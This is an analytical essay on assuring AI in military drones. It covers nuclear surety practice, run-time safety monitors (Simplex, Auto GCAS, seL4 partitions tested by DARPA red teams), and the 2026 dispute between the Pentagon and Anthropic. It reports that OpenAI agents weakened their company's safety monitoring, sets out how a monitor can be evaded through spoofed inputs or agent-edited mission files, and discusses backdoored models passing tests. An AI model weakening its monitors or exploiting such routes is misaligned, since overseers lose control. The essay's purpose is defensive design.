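| Nuclear safety analysis and technical evaluation | Carries target data, passes on critical signals or tests weapon components | Failures to meet the safety requirements, on the assumption that any faults are accidental |
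| Nuclear safety regression testing | Connects to critical software and has had an update | Any effect of the update on critical signals |

Developers may do the regression testing themselves. The other two require analysts who are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The analysts can't work for the same company as the developers. In government, analysts and developers can't share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. An analyst who leaves can't join the developer's team on that program for at least three years.

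The analysts also keep their tools independent, collecting their own copies of the compiler and other software from the original suppliers wherever they can. Developers must acquire compilers in a way that prevents a malicious supplier from inserting code into a nuclear weapon, for instance by buying them without revealing what they are for. Finally, the analysts rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result bit for bit with the version the developer delivered, to check that the program that will run matches the code they read.

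The testers also keep their tests secret, and their reports must describe a fault without revealing which procedure found it. This prevents a developer from tailoring the code to the tests, whether deliberately or by accident. Anything that looks like sabotage is reported directly to the Safety Center.

All of this depends on people being able to read the code. The U.S. Air Force says source code should be "intelligible and easily audited", including machine-generated code. Design documents and models can help the analysts, but can't be the sole basis of the evaluation.

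The Air Force began rewriting the manual in 2025. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reports that more than 80 specialists attended a three-day session and that the aims include giving developers flexibility and keeping up with new technology. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), a photograph from 4 June, gives the expected publication date as later that year. In July 2026 the Air Force's website still offered the 2020 edition with its August 2022 amendments, and no newer edition has been found. Neither announcement mentions machine learning, so there is no public indication of whether or how the new edition will cover it.

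In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI is entering nuclear systems before the safeguards for it exist, and calls for new reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

### Six warheads and eight zeros

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The missiles were going to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement and should have carried no nuclear warheads, but six of them did. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana the next day and waited there for hours before anyone noticed the warheads. For about a day and a half, nobody had known where they were.

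Airmen were supposed to check the missiles at several points, and each time they either skipped the check or did it badly. Plenty of people were present, but they all believed the warheads were dummies, so they didn't apply the nuclear rules. Two people who share a false assumption can both act on it without either seeing anything to report.

Custody of the warheads failed, but they were not armed, and the mistake didn't come close to causing a detonation. Custody had also failed the year before, when the military sent Taiwan sensitive parts of a nuclear missile instead of helicopter batteries. That mistake didn't come to light until 2008. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force responded to the two incidents by planning a new command for its nuclear bombers and missiles and a headquarters office for nuclear matters.

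The second episode is disputed. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch had been eight zeros until 1977. He said Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, chose the zeros because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, Foreign Policy reported in January 2014. Neither Blair nor the Air Force provided a document that settles the matter. Even if Blair was right, the code was only one of several safeguards, and a launch still needed more than one person.

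His story is plausible enough to be a useful warning, whether or not it is true. The organisation in charge of a lock meant to ensure "never" may care mostly about "always". A drone unit under fire would be similarly tempted to bypass the control if it had to wait for a distant signing authority to approve each model, and somebody would probably suggest keeping a spare signing key at the depot.

### Where the comparison breaks down

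The US government counted 3,748 warheads in its stockpile in September 2023, while Ukraine's manufacturers build well over a million drones a year. Keeping two people on watch at a site around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs. An army that spread 5,000 drones over 500 sites would need about 4,200 people just to keep that watch. That would be an absurd expense for $500 aircraft, and most armies couldn't find the people anyway.

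Custody is a bigger obstacle than numbers. A nuclear weapon spends almost its whole life in guarded places, so a gap in its custody is rare enough to investigate. An unattended sensor is out of custody as soon as the technician leaves. Tampering also doesn't require physical contact. A safety manual from the Department of Defense (1996) defined access to a nuclear weapon as "physical or electrical proximity" that gives someone the opportunity to tamper with it. By a similar definition, anyone who can send an update to a fleet of drones has access to all of them, wherever they are.

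The nuclear software analysis relies on reading the code, and there is no equivalent for a neural network. An analyst reading one weight per second would need about 250 years to get through a model with eight billion weights, and would still know very little about its behaviour. The final comparison is also hard to reproduce. Building a program twice from the same source with the same tools can give identical files, but training a network twice on the same data usually gives different weights, because training involves random choices and chips don't always add numbers in the same order. Analysts can still confirm that a drone has the approved weights, but they can't easily confirm that those weights came from the data the developer says it used.

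Nuclear certification is also too slow for models that are retrained often. Even when a nuclear system needs no special safety study, its programme office must submit its surety evaluation at least 60 days before it needs the certification. A team that retrains its recognition model every week would produce eight more versions in that time.

Under the Air Force's rule, certified critical software can't take input from continuously delivered software. This rules out keeping an autonomous drone's weapon controls in a small certified program while treating its recognition model as ordinary software that can change often. The weapon controls need the model's output to determine whether the vehicle below is a target. Removing the connection would make the drone safer, but then a person would have to choose the targets.

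The last and perhaps most basic difference is that nuclear surety is organised around one event that must not happen without an order, and engineers can list the signals that lead to it. The signal to release a drone's weapon is the same whether the drone is attacking the truck its owner intended or is about to kill a family. A permissive action link could control whether the drone could use its weapon at all, but not whether it attacked the right truck.

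Nor does the arithmetic of independent barriers help with that choice. Several checks that use the same camera image may all make the same mistake. Testers then have to measure the error rate directly, and to be 95% confident that it is below some value p, they need roughly this many trials without an error:

number of trials ≈ 3 / p

Demonstrating an error rate of one in a million would take three million trials without an error. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions the drone will meet, and the enemy is trying to change those conditions.

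### What an AI programme can borrow

Independent analysis carries over best, even without readable code. The analysts can build their own test images, look for backdoors, and examine the training data and the ordinary software around the model. Keeping their tests secret is, if anything, more valuable than it is for nuclear software. A developer that learns which images the analysts use could train the model on them, deliberately or not, and the model would pass without being any better in the field. Rules about who pays the analysts and where they may work next cost little by comparison and don't depend on the type of software.

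An analysis this thorough can't be finished every week. A reasonable compromise might be to analyse the training process, the fixed software and a full version of the model every few months, and to run a shorter set of independent tests on each weekly version. This leaves more risk than the Air Force would accept for a nuclear weapon, but without weekly updates, a unit facing new decoys may have a model that no longer recognises anything.

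The nuclear list of changes that call for new analysis is also worth copying. Developers often compress a model to fit a smaller chip, or move it to a different chip, and describe it as the same model, though its outputs can differ slightly afterwards. Under the Air Force's approach, either change would need its own testing.

Two-person approval works well for signing models. Two officials hold separate keys, and each device requires both signatures:

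accept the model if Verify(key A, Hash(manifest), signature A) = valid and Verify(key B, Hash(manifest), signature B) = valid

A thief with one key can't approve anything. If each official lets a bad model through one time in 50, and they make their mistakes independently, both will miss it one time in 2,500. If both rely on the same test report, they repeat the Minot airmen's mistake of not checking independently, and the figure stays close to one in 50. The second official should at least recompute the hash on a separate computer and see results from a different set of tests.

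Seals and custody records suit equipment that people handle, such as vehicles in depots and repair shops and the laptops that load models onto drones. A numbered seal costs very little. The record should show who had the equipment, when, and which model they loaded. If the record has an unexplained gap, a good default is the nuclear rule, which keeps the laptop or vehicle out of use until someone has cleared it. That rule can't be the default for equipment that works alone in the field.

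Continuous guarding, two people at every machine and ongoing vetting of staff are practical only where there are few things to protect. A drone fleet has one such place, the signing authority, where a handful of keys and computers determine what thousands of aircraft will run. A force could keep these keys and computers in a no-lone zone with vetted staff and sealed equipment. If two officials spent three hours signing each week's models, the work would take six person-hours a week, compared with 336 for two people guarding a single site around the clock.

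## Limits enforced outside the model

Even a well-guarded signing authority will probably approve a bad model at some point. To prepare for that, an owner can treat the model as untrusted and put a few hard limits in a small, separate component that can override the model and that the model can't change. These limits hold whether the drone is running the approved weights, a backdoored copy or random numbers. Constraints trained into the model may not, because a change to the weights can remove them.

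### The Simplex arrangement

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, traces to work by Sha in 2001. A complex controller, in this case the AI model, normally operates the machine. A run-time monitor tracks what the machine is doing and the action the model proposes next. A switching rule determines when control passes from the model to a simple fallback controller, which brings the machine to a safe state. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

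The fallback can be simple because it doesn't have to finish the mission. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety. The model on a reconnaissance drone has to find vehicles under trees, while the fallback may only need to make the drone hover and land.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the monitor and fallback together as a filter between the model and the motors:

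actual command = filter(state of the machine, command the model wants)

The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and either replaces unsafe ones or alters them as little as possible. Because it works the same way whatever produces the commands, engineers don't have to verify it again each time the model changes. A team that retrains its model every week could keep the same certified filter for years. The team still has to test the model, because a drone that constantly has to turn back from its limits is of little use, and Hobbs and colleagues intend the filter to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

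The hard part is deciding when to switch to the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it is still within its limit, but braking can't prevent a crash. The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still work, so it must predict what the fallback can do.

Some fallbacks are themselves too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check them during operation. Before passing on a command, the computer checks that the fallback would still have a safe plan afterwards. If not, it follows the last plan that passed. In simulation, this kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

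The design must also specify whether the model can regain control after the fallback takes over. In the traditional design the fallback keeps control for good, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. That is sensible if somebody has altered the model, but unnecessary if a gust of wind pushed the drone towards its limit. They propose handing control back, and retraining the neural controller in the field after it makes a mistake. Retraining would not suit a drone whose model has to match an approved file, because the retrained model would fail the next hash check.

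### A boundary in the air

Suppose a drone must stay inside a certain zone. The monitor needs the drone's distance from the boundary, its speed towards the boundary and the distance it needs to stop. It lets the model fly as long as:

d > v × t + v² / (2a) + e

Here d is the distance to the boundary, v the speed towards it, t the delay before braking starts, a the rate of braking and e the largest likely error in the drone's position. Suppose the delay is half a second, the drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the position error is 5 metres. At 20 metres a second, the drone needs 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres. At 10 metres a second, it needs 22.5 metres. The drone can therefore inspect something close to the boundary if the model slows it down first.

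A programmer could write this rule in a few dozen lines of code. A real monitor would be longer, since it has to read sensors and handle a boundary with many sides. A reviewer could still read it line by line and check what happens if, for example, the position reading is missing, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

The rule works only if the numbers in it are accurate. If a heavy load and a tailwind reduce the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the drone will travel 110 metres after the monitor intervenes 65 metres from the boundary, and stop 45 metres outside the zone. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee derived from a mathematical model of an aircraft is invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so its fallback has to be a turn. At 20 metres a second and a 30-degree bank, the turn has a radius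 of about 71 metres, and doubling the speed quadruples the radius.

The monitor's dependence on position data is a bigger weakness. An enemy can in effect move the boundary by feeding the drone false satellite signals, without touching the monitor or the model. The monitor can compare the satellite position with the drone's motion sensors and order a landing if they disagree. But the drones that navigate by matching camera images of the ground to a map rely on image software for their position. If that software shares a computer with the model, malware that controls the computer can falsify the position too.

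Relying on motion sensors alone avoids this problem, but their errors accumulate. If the error grows by 20 metres a minute, the monitor must add 200 metres to its margin after ten minutes without an external position fix. In a small zone, that would leave the drone nowhere to fly.

### Taking over from an F-16 pilot

The best-known fielded system of this kind, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), overrides human pilots and has been in service on F-16s since 2014. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that it predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If a crash looks likely, the system prompts the pilot to react. If the pilot doesn't, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a 5-g climb and returns control to the pilot.

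In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the company's Israeli chief gave the same figures as a minimum when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is also about to start installing it, on Super Hornets and Growlers.

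The test record is a better guide to the failure rate than the count of saves, which leaves out any crashes the system should have prevented. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights, with no failures. By the formula used earlier for error-free trials, this is good evidence that the system fails less often than about once in 560 attempts, provided the tests resembled real emergencies.

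An AI agent has now flown a modified F-16 in tests by the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (Smith, 2026, *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*). Auto GCAS could in principle guard against such an agent's mistakes without knowing its weights, but its design assumes a trustworthy pilot. The pilot can override it, and the Air Force ranks "do not interfere" above preventing collisions so that pilots can fly low on purpose. An altered model could use the override, so a version for AI pilots should remove it or require a signed command from the ground to use it.

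Limits can also conflict, for instance when a climb away from a hillside leads into the path of another aircraft. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a combined system to avoid both ground and air collisions. Anyone who adds a boundary monitor to a drone that already has collision avoidance will similarly need to combine the two.

Civil aviation has a standard for the general approach, ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It sets out an architecture for aircraft functions that developers haven't built to traditional aerospace standards. It offers run-time assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance", so a developer could meet a safety requirement by containing a neural network instead of proving it correct. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of the US aviation regulator and Boeing, explained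 the thinking behind the revision while it was under way. The title then referred only to unmanned aircraft, but the published version covers aircraft generally. A military buyer who adopts the standard should also specify how to protect the run-time monitor from a deliberate attacker.

### The helicopter that contained its attackers

A monitor that runs as an ordinary program beside the model is easy to build, but malware that takes over the computer can switch the monitor off. Running the monitor on a second computer solves much of this problem but adds some weight and expense. Alternatively, the operating system can divide one computer into partitions and stop software in one from interfering with the others.

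In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), DARPA tried partitions on the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team, hackers hired to attack the system, took over the original version and could have crashed it or flown it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

The weak point was the mission computer, which communicated with the ground station and sent commands to a separate flight computer. Its software was one large application running on Linux. Boeing's engineers split it into partitions and used seL4, a very small operating-system kernel, to keep them separate. They rebuilt the software for communications, cryptography and mission management. They left the camera software, which they expected to have vulnerabilities, on ordinary Linux in its own partition.

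DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team spent six weeks on its next attempt and failed. DARPA then gave the team all the code and documentation, access to all external communications, and full administrator control inside the camera partition. The team still couldn't get into any other part of the helicopter or disrupt anything outside the partition.

In February 2017 the red team attacked again while the helicopter was flying near Mesa, Arizona, this time also using a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the safety of the flight. DARPA reports that the two test pilots aboard noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

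This test is unusually good evidence because the attackers had far more help than a real enemy could expect. But it was a test by one team, and a better team might have found something they missed, so the mathematical proofs behind seL4 matter as well.

### What the proofs cover

The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code. Its developers wrote a computer-checked proof that the code always behaves as its specification says. They also proved that no component can gain more permissions than the system's access policy allows, or modify data that the policy doesn't let it modify. So if the policy doesn't let the model's partition write to the monitor, nothing running in that partition can change the monitor's code or boundary.

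seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. The hardware must work correctly and nobody may have tampered with it, which rules out a drone whose case the enemy has opened. Radiation that flips bits in memory also invalidates the proof. On Arm processors, developers have reviewed about 340 lines of low-level code by hand but not proved them correct, and the proof leaves out about 1,200 lines that run at start-up. Some properties also hold only on certain processors and configurations, so a buyer has to check the exact combination.

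The proof assumes that no other device on the machine overwrites the kernel's memory, which is a particular problem for AI systems. GPUs and other AI chips usually read and write memory directly, because passing every weight through the main processor would be slow. A chip with unrestricted access could overwrite the kernel or the monitor, and the proof would no longer apply. The designer has to verify the software that controls the chip or use hardware that restricts which parts of memory the chip can reach.

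The proofs also don't show that the monitor contains the right rule. Even a perfectly isolated monitor can let the drone leave its zone if its braking figure is wrong. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the proofs and the security of the whole helicopter remained informal.

### Making the method cheaper

DARPA's current PROVERS programme aims to get these tools used outside research projects. As part of it, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran existing mission software for a group of drones in an isolated seL4 partition, using a simulation that included the real computer hardware. The partition exposed only one interface to the rest of the system, and the team didn't change the software's source code. Avoiding code changes matters for armies that already have drones, because few will pay to rewrite working software.

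Writing the specifications and proofs is still slow, specialised work. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) had language models draft specifications and code, which conventional tools then checked. They tested this on the control system of an infant incubator. A coding model working from the requirements alone used about 19 million input tokens over 33 minutes without finishing a single block of the specification. Their system completed all its tasks when given reusable rules drawn from a worked example and error messages from the checking tools.

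An incubator is much simpler than an armed drone, but a boundary monitor may not be. The approach also reduces the need to trust the AI that wrote the code, provided a person reads the specification. A tool can prove that a program brakes at the specified distance, but it can't detect an error in that distance.

DARPA is also paying for trials on equipment in service. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced the first, on the MQ-9 Reaper drone, with more planned for the Navy, Army and NASA. Each trial lasts about 24 months, so the Reaper results may not arrive before mid-2027. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes smaller, 18-month projects in which a red team attacks the system before the new tools are installed, and the system is assessed again afterwards. That should show more clearly how much the tools help. Adoption is still limited, and according to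 the abstract for a July 2026 talk by Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, in CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), defence and aerospace companies still face barriers.

### When somebody changes the limit

In 2017 attackers used malware now known as TRITON to put their own code on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such controllers are separate from the computers that run the plant, and they shut equipment down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. During the attack, some of the controllers went into a safe state and shut down part of the plant, which is how the intrusion was discovered. Nobody was hurt. In 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence research institute over the attack.

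The shutdown was lucky for the owners, because if the attackers had disabled the controllers without triggering it, the staff would have gone on relying on a protection that no longer existed. A separate limit needs its own protection, including secure boot and signed software. Changing its program should also require somebody to turn a physical key or switch on the device. On a drone, the key or switch has to be in addition to the signature check.

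Using the same monitor throughout a fleet adds another risk, because a software fault in one copy is present in all of them. *GURU* notes that this is the main worry about shared failures in the digital controls of nuclear power stations, and that the established defence is to use different designs. A second monitor, written by another team for another type of chip, would be worth the expense for the few limits that matter most.

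Sometimes the system itself changes the limit. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission to do so. Instructing an agent to leave the monitoring alone cannot be relied on to prevent this, because the agent may misread or ignore the instruction. The limit must be enforced where the agent has no permission to change it, so that a bad decision by the agent cannot weaken it.

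The owner needs to list everything the monitor reads and check whether the agent can write to any of it. The list includes the boundary, the clock and the position estimate as well as the monitor's code. If an agent prepares the mission file and the monitor takes its boundary from that file, the agent chooses the boundary that the monitor enforces, even though seL4 protects the monitor itself.

An agent can also change a limit indirectly. If the control station's software moves the boundary whenever an agent asks, that agent effectively has permission to move it. The same is true if one drone's agent can send commands to another drone that has the permission.

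A useful rule is to let the agent tighten a limit during a mission but require a signed order from a person to loosen it. Tightening isn't always harmless, since an agent could shrink a drone's permitted zone until it had to land. A forced landing is usually only a nuisance for a reconnaissance drone, but a power station's controller might need a minimum as well as a maximum.

### Place, time and speed, but not the target

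The red team in the Little Bird's camera partition could still have sent false data to the rest of the helicopter, but the mission software checked what it received from the camera, and the camera wasn't essential to safe flight. An autonomous strike drone uses its camera and model to select targets. If an altered model labels an ambulance as a tank, it can misdirect an attack without breaking out of its partition, because the partition is designed to let the model's labels through.

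A monitor can check the drone's position and speed, the time, and how many weapons it has released. The monitor can't check whether the vehicle below is a tank without recognising tanks itself, which is the task the owner didn't trust the model to do. A second recognition model could help, but nobody can check that model line by line either, and it may make the same mistakes as the first.

Limits outside the model are easier to enforce for avoiding obstacles than for choosing lawful targets. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that is intended to provide verifiable collision avoidance even when a vehicle's obstacle detection is faulty. A laser or radar can measure the distance to something solid without identifying it, so a fairly simple program can decide when to brake. But no sensor can measure whether a target is lawful. The law of war protects civilians,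 medical vehicles, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and a target's status can change within hours, as when a truck that carried ammunition in the morning carries refugees in the afternoon.

The monitor could instead require a person's signed approval before each weapon release, and it can check that signature exactly. The person then makes the judgement, but may be relying on a picture that the suspect software has processed. Raw video sent by a separate route would be safer. Remote approval also requires a working radio link, and many of these drones are autonomous because the enemy jams the link.

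Without a link, the owner has to rely mostly on limits on place and time. An officer might permit attacks only in a zone that seems to contain no civilians, and only for the next thirty minutes. This works reasonably well on a closed-off stretch of front line but badly in a town. A car at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a two-kilometre-wide zone in under two and a half minutes, so a family could drive in long after the officer approved the zone, and the monitor would still permit the attack.

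## Changes made by vendors, owners and others with authority

An officer who can approve a drone's attack zone can also approve a larger one. None of the protections described so far prevents a change by someone with the authority to approve it. A signature shows that the holder of a key approved a file, so a device that checks signatures will install any file the keyholder approves.

Suppose a recognition model locks on to a vehicle only when it is at least 90% confident, and headquarters wants more attacks. The signing authority lowers the threshold to 60% in the configuration file, raises the version number and signs the new manifest. Every drone in the fleet accepts it. Secure boot, attestation and partition isolation all work as designed, because they are meant to enforce the signing authority's decisions. A critic might still consider the change tampering with an approved constraint,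 though headquarters would consider it an update.

Protecting a system from changes by people with authority over it requires dividing that authority among people who can refuse, and making its use visible to others. In 2026 the US government fought one AI company in court and negotiated with another over how to divide that authority between the company that trains a model and the military that uses it.

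### What NSPM-11 forbids

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Its assurance clause requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, prevent its use, or "materially modify" it without federal knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations summarizes this as a demand for no "kill switches", backed by contract termination. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though an agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year.

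The clause limits what a company is able to do, which is stricter than banning the action. A contract can forbid a supplier from switching off a model, but the supplier can still do so as long as the model runs on its own servers. To remove that ability, the government has to hold the weights and run them on machines it controls. Since the memorandum accepts contractual clauses as well as "other means", two agencies could both claim to comply while having very different protection.

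The memorandum also leaves unclear whether its phrase about knowledge and approval applies only to modifying a system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies it to disabling and degrading too, which would let a company keep a kill switch if the government agreed. The memorandum defines eleven terms but not "materially modify". New weights would presumably count, but a supplier that adjusted a filter to block one more kind of request might argue that the change wasn't material.

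None of this restricts the government's own changes. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "steerable", meaning that somebody can shape their internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. It holds commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and it rules out censorship and unlawful surveillance. It doesn't require an agency to get a second opinion before loosening a model's limits.

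The memorandum set two main deadlines. Officials had until 3 September to produce an updated directive on autonomous weapons, a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex. They had until 3 October to produce a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance and a set of standard testing methods. The public record shows few results so far, and the updated directive had not appeared by early December. Officials may still have met the deadlines, because the annex is secret and senior officials review the strategy and testing methods before publication. But suppliers cannot yet find out from public documents which changes count as material.

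### A model the company says it cannot reach

The assurance clause closely resembles the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used a version of Claude called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed analyzing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

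In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the same day that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and made the designation formal on 3 March.

The Pentagon held that a company should have no say in military operations. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Security Management, called the demand a "simple, common-sense request" and said the department didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible. In its public statement, Anthropic accepted that the department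 could choose its own contractors and offered to help it move to another supplier.

In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought somebody had crossed its red lines. He added that Claude might also degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The Pentagon would then, he wrote, be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors.

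Two Anthropic executives answered in sworn declarations that a deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own. They said that once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Claude Gov has a monitoring program that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't intervene. To change the model, the company has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the appeals court in Washington much the same in April.

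If that account is right, Claude Gov met NSPM-11's condition on changes in the field before NSPM-11 existed. The government didn't dispute the account. By the summer it offered the California court no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter the next version before delivery.

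That remaining worry is harder to dismiss. The court pointed out that the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install it, and that the government hadn't shown the tests to be inadequate. But tests only sample a model's behaviour, so a model can pass them all and still misbehave on an input nobody tried. This is also true of other suppliers' models, however, so it is a weak reason for excluding only Anthropic. The government answered that it no longer trusted the company.

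### Two courts and two laws

On 26 March 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued an injunction blocking the president's order and Hegseth's measures. The injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February and left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. According to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said at the time that the ban still stood.

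Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition of a supply chain risk in the law before her, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. She read the definition as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The government's conduct also counted against it. Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to the company that a deal was "very close".

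Hegseth had also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court explained that the law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it.

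Most of the argument was about the word "manipulate". CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took the word to mean arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, with or without a bad motive. For the majority, what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

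Judge Henderson dissented. She concluded from the text and history of the same law that Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Her objection is serious, because many suppliers limit how customers may use their products. The majority's reading also has some merit, since a supplier's honesty about its intentions does not help a commander whose system refuses an order at a critical moment.

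The courts also disagreed about the constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

The ruling relies heavily on restrictions built into the model. The opinion opens with its reasons for finding "ample support" for the exclusion. Restrictions that Anthropic encodes into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The opinion also describes how Anthropic blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it to follow a written set of principles called a constitution. Anthropic did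 all this before delivery, so the majority's reasoning doesn't depend on the company being able to reach a deployed model.

The incidents look milder in the California record. In one, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the overseas operation, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael also swore, however, that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. If so, the Pentagon had reason to worry that it might be unable to reach the company in an emergency.

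Hashes and attestation could not have settled this part of the dispute, because the weights that the Pentagon tested and approved contained the restrictions. A match would only have confirmed that the restrictions were still there.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

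### A company that keeps its hands on the controls

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified use on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic ran out. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it has red lines against mass domestic surveillance and against directing autonomous weapons, much like Anthropic's. But it accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and relies more on controls it operates itself, including classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses.

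| | Claude Gov, from Anthropic's sworn account | OpenAI's own account of its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company see how the military uses the model? | No | Its cleared staff are "in the loop", and it can verify that its red lines hold |
| Can it change the safeguards after deployment? | Only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon tests and approves | Yes, it runs and updates the classifiers |
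| What enforces the red lines? | Mainly the contract | The contract, the classifiers, the model's training and the company's staff |

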